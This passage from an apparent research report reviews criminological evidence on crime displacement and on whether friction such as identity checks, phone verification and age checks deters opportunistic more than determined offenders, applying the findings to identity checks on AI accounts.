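None of the studies above sorted offences by how determined the offender was, but research on gangs comes closer to doing so. Brantingham, Tita and Mohler (2021), in *Gang-related crime in Los Angeles remained stable following COVID-19 social distancing orders*, expected gang members to keep offending during the lockdown. In their account, gang members use violence to build and defend a reputation, and a lockdown doesn't remove that need. Neighbours who stay indoors may also leave the streets to the gangs.

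The study used weekly police figures from January 2016 to September 2020. Police gang specialists decide which crimes count as gang-related, based on signs such as a suspect's known membership or a drive-by shooting. The study fitted a forecasting model to the weeks before 16 March 2020 and checked whether later weeks fell outside the forecast range. Gang-related assaults, robberies and gun crimes mostly stayed within that range, which looks like determined offenders ignoring an obstacle.

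But most non-gang violence also stayed within the expected range, apart from a few brief spikes in summer. The relevant comparison, between gang and non-gang crime, showed no clear difference. In tests on simulated data, the model generally had little power to detect artificial changes of 10 to 50 percent lasting four or eight weeks, so it could easily have missed a fall as large as the one that Campedelli and colleagues found in robbery. Gang robberies had also declined in the second half of 2019, for unknown reasons, and had settled at a lower level before lockdown began.

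Evidence from Mexico better supports the idea that organised criminals kept offending during lockdown. Nivette and colleagues cite findings from Mexico City that conventional crime fell while homicide, extortion and kidnapping, all linked to organised crime, did not. *The U-shaped crime recovery during COVID-19* reports that across Mexico, assault, theft and fraud dropped sharply when lockdown began and returned when it ended, but homicide, extortion and petty drug crime showed no sign of falling.

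Estévez-Soto (2021), in *Crime and COVID-19*, also found that most kinds of crime fell in Mexico City, and compared the falls with the number of passengers on the metro and rapid buses. Fewer journeys accounted for only part of the decline. His data miss most crimes, because victims in the city report only about 8 percent of them and prosecutors open a file on about 6 percent. Trends in the files are informative only if that share stays roughly steady, as it had over the previous decade.

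Even if organised crime did persist, that may be because lockdown hardly hindered it. An extortionist can collect by telephone, and a drug dealer's customers still want drugs. Such people may be very determined, but a stay-at-home order tests their determination only if it makes their work harder. The evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Aikebaier reports that extortion in Brazil fell by at least 41.6 percent, along with theft and robbery, even though the researchers found no change in organised crime.

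Shen, Fu and Noguchi (2021) separated crimes in Japan by whether they were planned, which is closer to determination than motive or seriousness is. Using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change under a measure with the change expected without it, they estimated that the 2020 lockdown cut violent crime rates by 12.7 percent and property crime rates by 20.9 percent. Premeditated crimes, such as breaking and entering and sexual assault, fell more than non-premeditated crimes, such as homicide.

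Planned crimes fell more than unplanned ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect if lockdown had stopped impulsive offenders and left planners alone. Aikebaier describes this result as a larger fall in "intentional" than in "non-intentional" crimes, but the two groups differed in planning rather than intent, since someone who kills in a sudden rage may well intend to kill. A burglar who plans will notice that every flat in the street is occupied and may decide to wait, while two people in a furious argument are unlikely to consider the circumstances before they fight. Planning can make people more responsive to obstacles, as Clarke's account of offenders who weigh risk and effort would predict.

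The Japanese result is limited because it classifies whole categories of crime as planned or unplanned, although some killers plan for months and some burglars act on impulse. A proper test would track planned and unplanned cases of the same offence.

### Why lockdown is a weak model of friction

Lockdown mostly changed how many potential victims criminals could reach. Streets emptied and homes filled, which in routine activity theory means fewer targets and more guardians. In the threshold model, this lowers the benefit B of going out to commit a crime. An identity check on an AI account raises the friction F but leaves B unchanged, because a scammer who passes the check can still deceive as many people as before. Lockdown was therefore more like switching off an AI feature for everyone than like adding an identity check.

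The loss of targets also makes it hard to infer anything about offenders from a fall in crime. Estévez-Soto notes that in July 2020 Mexico's security ministry claimed a 22 percent reduction in robberies of businesses over the first half of the year, without acknowledging that most businesses had been closed for three of those months. Robbers need not have become any less willing to rob. In many countries in Europe and Latin America, movement around shops and places of recreation fell by more than 80 percent at the height of lockdown. In a city where such outings fell by 80 percent and thefts by 47 percent, the number of thefts per outing would have risen more than two and a half times. (The two figures come from different sets of places, so this is only an illustration.)

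Lockdown also applied to a whole city at once. A thief who found one shop closed would usually find the next one closed too, and couldn't buy a cheap workaround. Someone who dislikes one AI company's identity check can try another company, so the lockdown figures may greatly overstate what a single company's friction could achieve. But identity checks also take away anonymity, and lockdown did nothing comparable to offenders, so the lockdown studies can't show how strongly that loss would deter them.

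Lockdown may also have made some people more inclined to offend. Campedelli and colleagues draw on general strain theory, which holds that stress, isolation and money troubles push people towards crime, especially crimes of anger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing bars prevented 15 assaults a week while tension at home caused 15 others. Police would record no change, even though the closures had prevented assaults. An unchanged rate of expressive crime therefore doesn't show that obstacles fail to deter angry people. A phone check may irritate AI users, but it doesn't add the strain of being confined at home with someone they are angry with.

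The falls were also brief. Across the 27 cities, crime was lowest two to five weeks after restrictions began, then gradually rose back towards its earlier level. In England and Wales, *Six months in* reports that weapon possession offences were about a quarter below the expected level in April 2020 and back to it by August. Criminal damage followed a similar course. Governments were relaxing their rules over the same months, so these figures can't show whether offenders also learned to work around the restrictions. Such learning matters more for AI, where a check may stay in place for years and one person who finds a way past it can tell thousands of others.

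The studies provide little evidence of where the blocked crime went. Nivette and colleagues found no evidence for or against a shift among the six crimes they measured, and they had no comparable data on fraud and cybercrime. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* reports that the two kinds of crime diverged in Northern Ireland. Aikebaier reports that fraud and cybercrime in the United Kingdom rose above predicted levels, particularly online shopping and auction fraud and the hacking of email and social media accounts.

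The rise in online fraud could have come entirely from existing fraudsters, who had more victims because people stuck at home were shopping and socialising online. Police figures count offences, so the total would be the same whether thieves had taken up online fraud or existing fraudsters had committed more of it.

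## What offenders do when one way of offending is blocked

Evaluations of ordinary crime prevention can give better evidence than the lockdowns of where blocked crime goes, because a lock or a barrier protects some targets and leaves others exposed. They suggest that prevention usually stops more crime than it displaces. But crime has moved most easily where offenders had a close substitute, as many AI misusers do.

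### How researchers detect displacement

Most evaluations test for displacement to other places. Researchers compare crime before and after a measure in three areas: the treated area, a ring around it, and a similar area too far away for the measure to affect. They use the distant area to estimate what would have happened without the measure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every door in a few streets gets a new lock. Burglaries there fall from 200 a year to 120, and burglaries in the surrounding ring fall from 300 to 290. Over the same period, burglaries in the distant area fall by 10 percent. Without the locks, the treated streets would then have had 180 burglaries and the ring 270. The treated streets had 60 fewer than expected and the ring had 20 more, so

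net effect = (180 − 120) + (270 − 290) = 40 burglaries prevented

A third of the blocked burglaries moved to the surrounding ring, and the other two-thirds did not happen. Without the distant area for comparison, the ring would have looked like a success, because burglaries fell in the ring too. If the ring had recorded only 250 burglaries, 20 fewer than expected, the difference would count as diffusion of benefits.

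This method can miss a lot of displacement. If the 20 displaced burglaries had spread across a city that has 10,000 a year, nobody could have distinguished them from ordinary variation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* adds that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or switch to an offence that rarely comes to light, such as shoplifting or internet fraud. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, points out that most research covers small schemes and their immediate surroundings. Few studies check whether offenders wait for a better time.

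### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which included more than 570 checks for displacement or diffusion. Signs of displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 percent, so about half showed neither.

| Type | What changes | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
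|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 percent is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the crime prevented. Where crime moved in those cases, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the treated area.

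Spatial diffusion was more common than spatial displacement, but for every other type, displacement was more common than diffusion. The other types are more relevant to AI because a misuser who switches chatbots changes method or target rather than location. Researchers checked for a change of method only 49 times and a change of target only 80 times, and they may have checked mainly where they already suspected such a change. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer, so the rates are only a general guide.

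Later meta-analyses, mostly of police work, pooled effect sizes instead of counting how often effects appeared. Of 44 studies of policing focused on small areas, 16 had suitable data. On average, crime fell in the targeted areas without rising significantly nearby. Forty more recent tests of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the worst streets, suggested that crime also fell slightly in surrounding areas (a "diffusion of benefits"). These results are less solid than the number of studies suggests, because many studies examined only the next block or two and had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group.

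*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, covers peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some sign of it. That is about twice the rate in Guerette and Bowers, but CREST counted whole studies, while the earlier review counted each check for displacement within a study. A study that found displacement in one of five checks would count as one positive result out of one in CREST's review, but one out of five in the earlier review.

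CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. This argument is weak, because researchers who notice a fall in nearby crime have a reason to write about diffusion, while those who see no change may never mention it. More studies in the review found displacement than found diffusion.

One of CREST's cases closely resembles the problem of people getting around identity checks. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, cocaine traffickers recruited port employees who could pass the new checks. The employees bypassed the checks for the traffickers or gave them information and access cards.

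### Who moves and who stops

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether a blocked offender switches to something else depends largely on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether there are other opportunities nearby. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs are more likely to keep going than casual offenders, because casual offenders rarely make the effort to find a new target or learn a new skill.

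The evidence so far fits the idea that friction mainly stops opportunists, but offenders' motives complicate it. The Center expects instrumental offenders, who want money, to look for another target that pays about as well, and expressive offenders to be less likely to switch once the situation that provoked them has changed. Yet during the Los Angeles lockdown, the clearest falls were in instrumental crimes. If the Center is right, the crimes that fall most when an opportunity closes are also the most likely to move elsewhere. An AI company could then see a large drop in fraud and a small drop in harassment but still have prevented more harassment than fraud, because much of the fraud had moved elsewhere.

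The two predictions conflict for casual offenders who want money. The Center gives the example of a shoplifter who occasionally steals from the local supermarket and is unlikely to travel to a distant one when the local one improves its security. Similarly, many women in street prostitution in London had taken it up only because it was an easy way to earn money, and when a crackdown made it harder and riskier, many gave it up altogether.

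Offenders with weak motives can also switch to another way of offending if it is easy enough. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other routes. Drunk drivers are not professional criminals, but taking another road home requires almost no extra effort.

These predictors rest more on theory and examples than on tests. Few studies, if any, have predicted in advance which offenders would switch and then checked whether they did. In interviews published in 1984, 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Burglars may act differently from how they describe themselves to an interviewer.

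### Thieves and violent offenders in Bogotá

The best attempt to compare crimes for gain with crimes of passion is an experiment that Blattman and colleagues ran with Bogotá's city government in 2016. They randomly assigned 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) to extra policing, better lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. On the 756 segments with extra policing, patrol time rose from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. The researchers also tracked crime on tens of thousands of other segments within 250 metres of those in the experiment.

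Blattman and colleagues' main estimate is that property crime across the city rose by 990 reported offences, or 4 percent, and violent crime fell by 177, or 1 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The gap between them was borderline significant, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the measures affected both kinds of crime equally. The researchers suggest that a thief who meets a patrol steals somewhere nearby instead, while a person who misses the chance to commit an assault may no longer want to commit one.

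That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A rough calculation from the study's estimates gives about 40 fewer property crimes on the treated streets and about 1,000 more on the streets nearby. Displacement can't explain most of that rise unless each blocked crime led to about 25 others, so chance or another cause must account for much of it. The estimated effect of extra patrols on nearby property crime also changed from a small rise to a small fall when the researchers counted the treated streets near each segment instead of only recording whether there were any.

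The abstract of the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), still reports that crime moved nearby, "especially property crimes", but no longer mentions the 5 percent fall in homicide and rape that the earlier abstract called promising. The evidence is stronger that doubling patrols on these streets did not cut the city's crime by more than about 2 percent.

Blattman and colleagues also cite a separate trial in Bogotá that publicised how many arrests police had made at particular places. Reports of planned crimes fell there, but reports of crimes of passion did not. Together, the two results suggest that people who offend for gain may be quicker both to avoid a risk and to look for a way round it.

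### Helmet fines in West Germany

A helmet law is more like friction on an AI system than a police patrol is, because it puts a small demand on every motorcyclist, honest or not, while a patrol adds risk for offenders on one street. Once police began to fine riders without helmets, a thief without one stood out. Someone who planned a theft could bring a helmet, but someone who noticed an unguarded motorcycle on the way home probably didn't have a helmet with them.

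*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) examines motorcycle theft in West Germany after helmets became compulsory. The country required helmets on faster motorcycles from 1976 and on slower ones from 1978, but set no penalty, and thefts did not fall. After on-the-spot fines began in August 1980, thefts dropped from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*. The study attributes the gradual fall to stricter enforcement and growing awareness of the rule.

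The researchers checked whether thieves had replaced the 100,000 lost motorcycle thefts with the most similar crimes. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, roughly the same increase as in the years before the fines. Even if all 6,000 extra car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would account for only 6 percent of the drop. Bicycle thefts rose for two years and then fell, and by 1986 there were more than 50,000 fewer than in 1980.

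However, all other forms of theft together rose by 21 percent, from 1.86 million to 2.26 million. Thieves in general had therefore not become less active, which makes the helmet rule a more likely cause of the fall in motorcycle theft. But with an increase this large, 100,000 thefts could have shifted from motorcycles to other targets without being noticed. Mayhew and colleagues think such a shift is unlikely, because few other crimes offer a ride home or the thrill of a motorcycle at a similar risk.

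The study is often useful to people who argue that small obstacles stop opportunists, and the researchers did predict that pattern. They expected the rule to deter joyriders and people who needed a lift, but to have little effect on thieves who wanted to sell the motorcycle or keep it. They thought a thief who steals for a living would have "the wit to equip himself with a helmet". But the police figures did not separate these groups. The researchers inferred from the size of the fall that perhaps most thefts had been opportunistic, so the fall can't also be evidence that opportunists were the ones who stopped. The case does establish that needing a helmet, which anyone could buy, was enough to prevent most thefts of a popular target.

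### Identity checks on Swedish cheques

In the 1960s, Swedish banks reimbursed shops for bad cheques. For amounts under 300 kronor, they paid even if the shop had not asked for identification, so shops had no reason to check who was signing. Thieves who got hold of a chequebook could spend it one cheque at a time. Recorded cheque crimes rose from about 10,000 in 1965 to more than 39,000 in 1970.

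From 1 July 1971, the banks ended the guarantee and anyone who paid by cheque had to show identification. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn (1981), in *Macro-measures against Crime*, report that cheque crimes fell to 7,315 in 1972 and 4,926 in 1973. They stayed below a quarter of the 1970 level until at least 1978. Before the change, police were already solving more than half of these crimes and most of the active forgers had received penalties, but cheque crime had kept growing. Checking identification at the counter worked better than the prospect of later punishment, as the rational choice perspective would predict.

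It is unclear how much of the fall the identity check caused. Shops now bore the loss from a bad cheque, so they had a reason to refuse doubtful ones. Cheques also almost disappeared from shops for a few years, so honest customers had largely stopped using them too. Cheque crime remained low after cheques came back, which suggests that the new rules did more than reduce cheque use.

The most valuable part of the study follows individual offenders, which most displacement research doesn't do. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn traced people whom the Stockholm police had caught for cheque forgery in 1970 and compared their later convictions with those of 1975 forgers and of people convicted of theft and similar crimes in both years. Within two years, none of the 1970 forgers had been convicted of robbery, the crime many Swedes had feared forgers would turn to. The researchers also found no systematic switch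 to other crimes.

Over three years, the forgers with the worst criminal records reoffended less than people with similar records in the other groups, even though they might have been the most likely to find another source of income. About half of the forgers were injecting drug users, who in theory should be especially likely to switch. More than half of the forgers had also committed thefts around the time of their offence. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn conclude that people used cheque fraud to supplement their other crimes when it was easy.

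Convictions give an incomplete picture because many thefts go unsolved. The authors also acknowledge that forgers may have made up their losses by stealing more in each theft, in which case the number of offences would overstate the fall in harm.

A Swedish forger with a stolen chequebook faced an identity check at every payment, whereas an AI user faces it only once per account. The closest AI equivalent of the Swedish rule would be a new identity check for each sensitive task, which few honest users would accept.

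### Steering locks and immobilisers

Steering locks are the main counterexample to the hopeful cases. From about 1970, new cars sold in Britain had to have a steering column lock. The share of stolen cars that were new fell from 20.9 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft hardly changed, because thieves took older cars instead. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, at least in the short run. An older car without the lock served most thieves just as well, whereas the German fines applied to nearly every motorcycle and no other vehicle was quite the same.

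The electronic immobiliser, a better device, provided another such test. It prevents hot-wiring by keeping the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records for 1995 to 2008 to compare cars of the same model built before and after the device became standard, allowing for each car's age and general trends in theft.

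The device cut a car's risk of theft by an estimated 72 percent. The risk for cars without it rose by about 26 percent, although that estimate is imprecise. So some thieves turned to older cars, as they had in Britain, but this time total thefts fell considerably. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates the overall reduction at 40 percent after allowing for displacement. Brown and Thomas (2003), in *Aging Vehicles*, likewise found that British immobilisers displaced some thefts to other cars but prevented more than they displaced.

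Research on immobilisers also provides the most direct test of whether an obstacle stops casual offenders more than determined ones. Police usually can't tell why someone stole a car, but they know whether it was recovered. Joyriders and people who want a lift tend to abandon the car, which counts as a temporary theft, while professionals sell it or strip it for parts, which counts as a permanent one. The measure is imperfect because police sometimes recover cars stolen by professionals, but it separates the two groups within one kind of crime, which the lockdown studies could not do.

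Rick Brown examined 16 studies from the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and the United States in *Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation*. Fifteen indicated that immobilisers had reduced theft, and the reductions were mostly larger for temporary thefts than for permanent ones. Western Australia required immobilisers in used cars as well as new ones from 1999. A study cited in *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, an Australian Institute of Criminology paper, estimated that vehicle theft there fell by 8 percent a year and attributed the fall to fewer temporary thefts.

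This is good evidence for the hypothesis, especially because it comes from several countries. Joyriders also arguably had a better substitute than professional thieves, since an old car without an immobiliser is enough for a night of driving around, and such cars remained on the road for many years. Professionals mostly want newer cars to sell, and within a few years nearly all of those had immobilisers. Temporary theft still fell more, which suggests that many joyriders gave up when their usual method failed.

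An owner who gets a stolen car back usually loses less than one who doesn't, so if immobilisers mainly prevented temporary thefts, the number of thefts probably fell by a larger percentage than owners' total losses did. But immobilisers also affected professionals. Brown's comparison implies that permanent theft often fell too, though by less than temporary theft.

Determined thieves could get round an immobiliser by stealing the key from a house or a changing room, or by hauling the car away on a truck, both of which take more time and risk than hot-wiring. About ten years after immobilisers appeared, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Van Ours and Vollaard note that this takes preparation and technical knowledge, which particularly hinders occasional offenders. Brown (2017), in *Vehicle crime prevention and the co-evolutionary arms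 race*, describes the history of car security as a series of improvements that offenders eventually defeat. The gap between casual and professional thieves may therefore widen as a measure ages, because professionals learn to beat it first.

### From streets to software

Some of the factors that limit displacement in a city should also apply online. People keep to methods they know, and even highly motivated offenders lose time looking for a new one, so they offend less during the search.

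Other limits on switching largely disappear with chatbots. Criminologists use the term "familiarity decay" for the finding that offenders are less likely to offend in a place the further it is from where they live, work and shop. Travelling takes effort, and a burglar on an unfamiliar street doesn't know the exits and may attract attention. Someone blocked by one chatbot can find another with a quick search, and the new one works in much the same way and carries little risk to try. AI companies also usually welcome new customers, whereas drug dealers may keep newcomers out of their territory.

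Workarounds also spread faster in AI misuse than in car theft. Each car thief needed equipment and practice to defeat an immobiliser, whereas a misuser may need only the name of an AI service without identity checks to avoid them.

Diffusion of benefits is probably weaker online too. Offenders can find out within minutes whether another company asks for a passport, so they are less likely to overestimate how far a measure extends.

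How many services adopt a measure may then matter more than how strict it is. If only one AI company adds a check, people can switch to unprotected services, much as thieves could still steal older cars when only new British cars had steering locks. If all the main companies added one, the situation would be closer to the German helmet fines, except that open-weight models would remain available. Unlike old cars without immobilisers, which were eventually scrapped, downloaded model files don't wear out, although newer models may make them less attractive.

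The evaluations above can't show how much these differences matter, because none of them followed people from one online service to another. Measuring the effect would take data from the services that misusers might switch to, as would measuring movement between sites that host sexual deepfakes.

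## Identity and login checks on other online services

Email providers, social networks and other websites used phone, login and identity checks long before AI companies did. The closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis comes from Google, which used the same checks against attackers who put very different amounts of effort into each victim.

### Google's login checks

When someone signs in to a Google account from an unfamiliar place or device, Google may ask for more than a password, such as a code texted to the owner's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined about 350,000 such checks that Google showed to hijackers between February and May 2018.

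Most of the checks, 300,000, went to bots, programs that try leaked passwords on millions of accounts. Another 50,867 went to bulk phishers, who trick large numbers of people into typing their passwords into fake login pages. The other 453 went to targeted attackers, who try to break into one particular person's account. Some of these attackers work for hire. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the study, reports that criminal groups charge about $750 to break into a single account and may keep trying for over a month.

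The researchers calculated a block rate for each check:

block rate = 1 − (checks passed ÷ checks shown)

The table gives the main results with 95 percent margins of error. A dash means the paper gives no rate, usually because there were fewer than ten cases.

| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on the owner's phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Enter a code texted to the owner's phone | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
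| Enter a code from an authenticator app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | – |
| Enter a code sent to the owner's backup email | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | – |
| Enter a code texted to any phone | 100% ± 1 | 45% ± 2 | – |
| State the backup email address | 73% ± 2 | 68% ± 1 | 79% ± 26 |
| State the owner's phone number | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| State the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | – |

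Codes texted to the owner's phone best fit the hypothesis that friction deters opportunistic misuse more than determined misuse. They stopped essentially all the bots, 96 percent of phishing attempts and 76 percent of targeted attempts, so targeted attempts succeeded about six times as often as phishing attempts. Only two targeted attacks faced a physical security key, and both were blocked.

Questions about the account owner don't show the same pattern. Asking for the backup email address worked about equally well against all types of attackers. Asking for the phone number may have worked better against targeted attackers than against phishers, though the sample is small. Phishers probably do well on such questions because victims type the answers into the phishing page. So an attacker's success depends on what they have already stolen as well as how hard they try.

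The study compares attackers by how much they invest in each account, not by whether they are casual or professional, since the people behind bots and bulk phishing may also be full-time criminals. Someone who runs a bot against millions of accounts expects very little from each, while someone who expects $750 for one account can spend hours persuading its owner to read out a code. In the threshold model, the first attacker has a tiny margin per account and the second has a large one, and the results for texted codes follow the order the model predicts.

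The researchers couldn't assign the checks at random. Google showed each account the strongest check it expected the real owner to pass, so the accounts in one row of the table may differ from those in another. Some bots may also have been built only to test whether a password worked, in which case they never attempted the check.

The rates also apply to single checks, and a determined attacker can try again. With a 24 percent chance of success each time, an attacker who made three independent attempts would get in 56 percent of the time. Some attackers who failed faced as many as 12 checks before they gave up. Thomas and Moscicki write that Google's automatic protections prevented as many as 66 percent of the targeted attacks, which is lower than the rate for either check on the owner's phone. The paper itself gives no overall rate for targeted attacks because its data included only 214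 targeted accounts.

Most of these checks require something that belongs to the victim, but a person opening an AI account can use any working phone. The best comparison is therefore a code that can be texted to any phone, which adds a step without proving identity. This check stopped the bots, but phishers passed it 55 percent of the time.

Honest users passed that check only 42 to 43 percent of the time, mostly because they gave up or chose a different check. These figures understate how often honest users could get into their accounts. In one of the two samples, they could skip the check after five seconds and still get in, and 97 percent of people who faced a login check reached their account within a week. Still, phishers passed the check more often than honest users. Anderljung and Hazell warn that a restriction may reduce use more than misuse, and this seems to apply here, at least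 on the first attempt.

### The price of getting past a phone check

Dealers openly sell the use of phone numbers for verifying fake accounts. They run "SIM farms", which use large numbers of SIM cards to receive verification texts, and a buyer pays for a single code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Its creators describe it in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). According to beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, they found seventeen vendors and took prices from five of the ten with the most web traffic, preferring those that published both price and stock.

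Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports that a code costs an average of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. The average is 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The hypothetical scammer who needed 500 accounts would pay $40 for Facebook codes and $510 for WhatsApp codes.

For a scammer who needs 500 accounts, the market price of a verification code is a good measure of friction. The scammer can't pass 500 checks with one phone, so each additional account costs roughly that price, and the check deters any use that earns less than that per account. People who buy codes for 8 cents presumably expect to make more than that from each account.

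The price is a poor measure of how much a phone check deters someone who needs only one account. They can use their own phone for free if they don't mind being traceable. If they do mind, having to find a dealer, work out how to pay and trust the dealer to deliver will probably put them off more than the 8 cents. A phone check could therefore deter a nervous beginner while costing an experienced bulk buyer almost nothing per account.

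A code also costs less than a working account. If a company closes nine out of ten fake accounts before their owners can use them, it takes an average of ten 8-cent codes, or 80 cents, to get one working account.

The price of a phone number for verifying fake accounts depends partly on the cost of SIM cards. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* reports that numbers cost close to $5 in Japan and about $3 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and more tightly regulated. These higher prices protect a platform only if it takes a number's country into account, because otherwise buyers can use numbers from the cheapest country.

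Prices may also depend on how the platform uses the phone number. Bluewin links the higher prices on WhatsApp and Telegram to other people being able to see a user's number there. Someone posing as a local probably needs a local number rather than the cheapest one available. Particle.news instead attributes the price gap to stricter vetting by messaging apps, and both explanations could be true.

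Demand also affects the price of codes. Bluewin reports that prices rise before national elections, presumably because more people want fake accounts then. A rising price may therefore mean that a check has become harder to pass, or only that misuse is increasing. Distinguishing the two would also require knowing how many codes dealers sell.

Low prices may still deter the least profitable misuse. In the Google study, bots failed virtually every check that asked for a code sent to any phone, and Doerfler and colleagues suggest that phone numbers were too expensive for bots to use at scale. The Cambridge prices are seven years newer, so the two findings can't be combined exactly, but an attacker who tries millions of accounts could easily find even 8 cents too expensive.

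Phone checks haven't stopped the wider trade in accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that markets for fraudulent accounts have kept growing since December 2024. Fake email accounts matter most because nearly every other service, including AI platforms, asks for an email address at sign-up.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Bot operators and account dealers have a commercial reason to pay for a workaround. Age checks on pornography sites test what ordinary people do. Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 that require these sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors in most of these states. Its closest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, mostly ignored the laws. Blocked users could switch to one of those sites or use a VPN, which would make them appear to be somewhere else.

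In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) tracked browsing on about 555,000 computers and phones with their owners' consent. They compared devices in states where Pornhub closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. The tracking software ran on the device, so it recorded visits even when the user had a VPN.

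Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, where nothing changed. Of the other 50 hours, about 30 continued on the restricted sites, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped. The researchers attribute the 30 hours to VPNs, although they couldn't observe VPN use directly.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, but time on all adult sites fell by only 8 percent, so a company that looked only at its own site would have greatly overestimated the effect. Pornhub's own figures for these states would have shown an even larger drop, because people who use a VPN appear to be located elsewhere.

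Louisiana is a better model of an identity check than the states where Pornhub closed, because the site stayed open there and checks IDs through an outside firm. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has said that the site's traffic in Louisiana fell by 80 percent. This figure also leaves out people who switched to a VPN, and Aylo campaigns for a different kind of age check. Still, the drop suggests that many people will avoid a site that requires ID when they have other options, even if what they want to do is legal.

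*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in searches. It compared states that passed age-verification laws with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 percent, while searches for its main rival that did not comply were up 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 percent.

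The first two percentages start from different totals, so their similar size doesn't mean the rival gained about as many searches as the first site lost. If the first site had 1,000 searches and the rival had 500, the first would lose 510 and the rival would gain only about 240. Google Trends, the source of the data, shows relative interest rather than the number of searches. It also locates people by their IP address, so anyone already using a VPN drops out of the state's figures.

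A 2025 paper from the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, found that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks, while the rise in searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading. People may have kept using VPNs after the rise in searches ended, since someone who has installed one doesn't need to search for it again.

These results seem to contradict the idea that casual users simply give up, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says casual offenders do. Most viewers presumably weren't strongly attached to a particular site, yet most of the viewing on restricted sites continued one way or another. The alternatives were free, similar and easy to find, and adults who used them broke no law. People who misuse AI may worry more about getting caught, and so stop more readily.

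However, total hours mostly reflect heavy users. Among devices that visited adult sites at all, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week, the middle third 1.9 minutes and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. The lighter two-thirds accounted for only about 5 percent of the time, so the total would barely have changed if they had all stopped. Brown and colleagues also leave the lightest users out of their estimates for separate groups, because percentage changes from such a small base mean little. The study therefore doesn't show how many casual users gave up.

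Both the desire and the ability to get around a block mattered. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If AI misusers are similar, a young person with a passing interest in misuse may get past a check that would stop an older, more motivated person.

### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

The age laws left several large sites open, but police have tried to close the whole market for booters. These websites sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little technical skill. Some use booters to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt online exams at school, which is closer to opportunistic misuse than most cybercrime is. Closing a booter makes its customers look for another supplier, as someone turned away by an AI company must,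 though it doesn't add a check for them.

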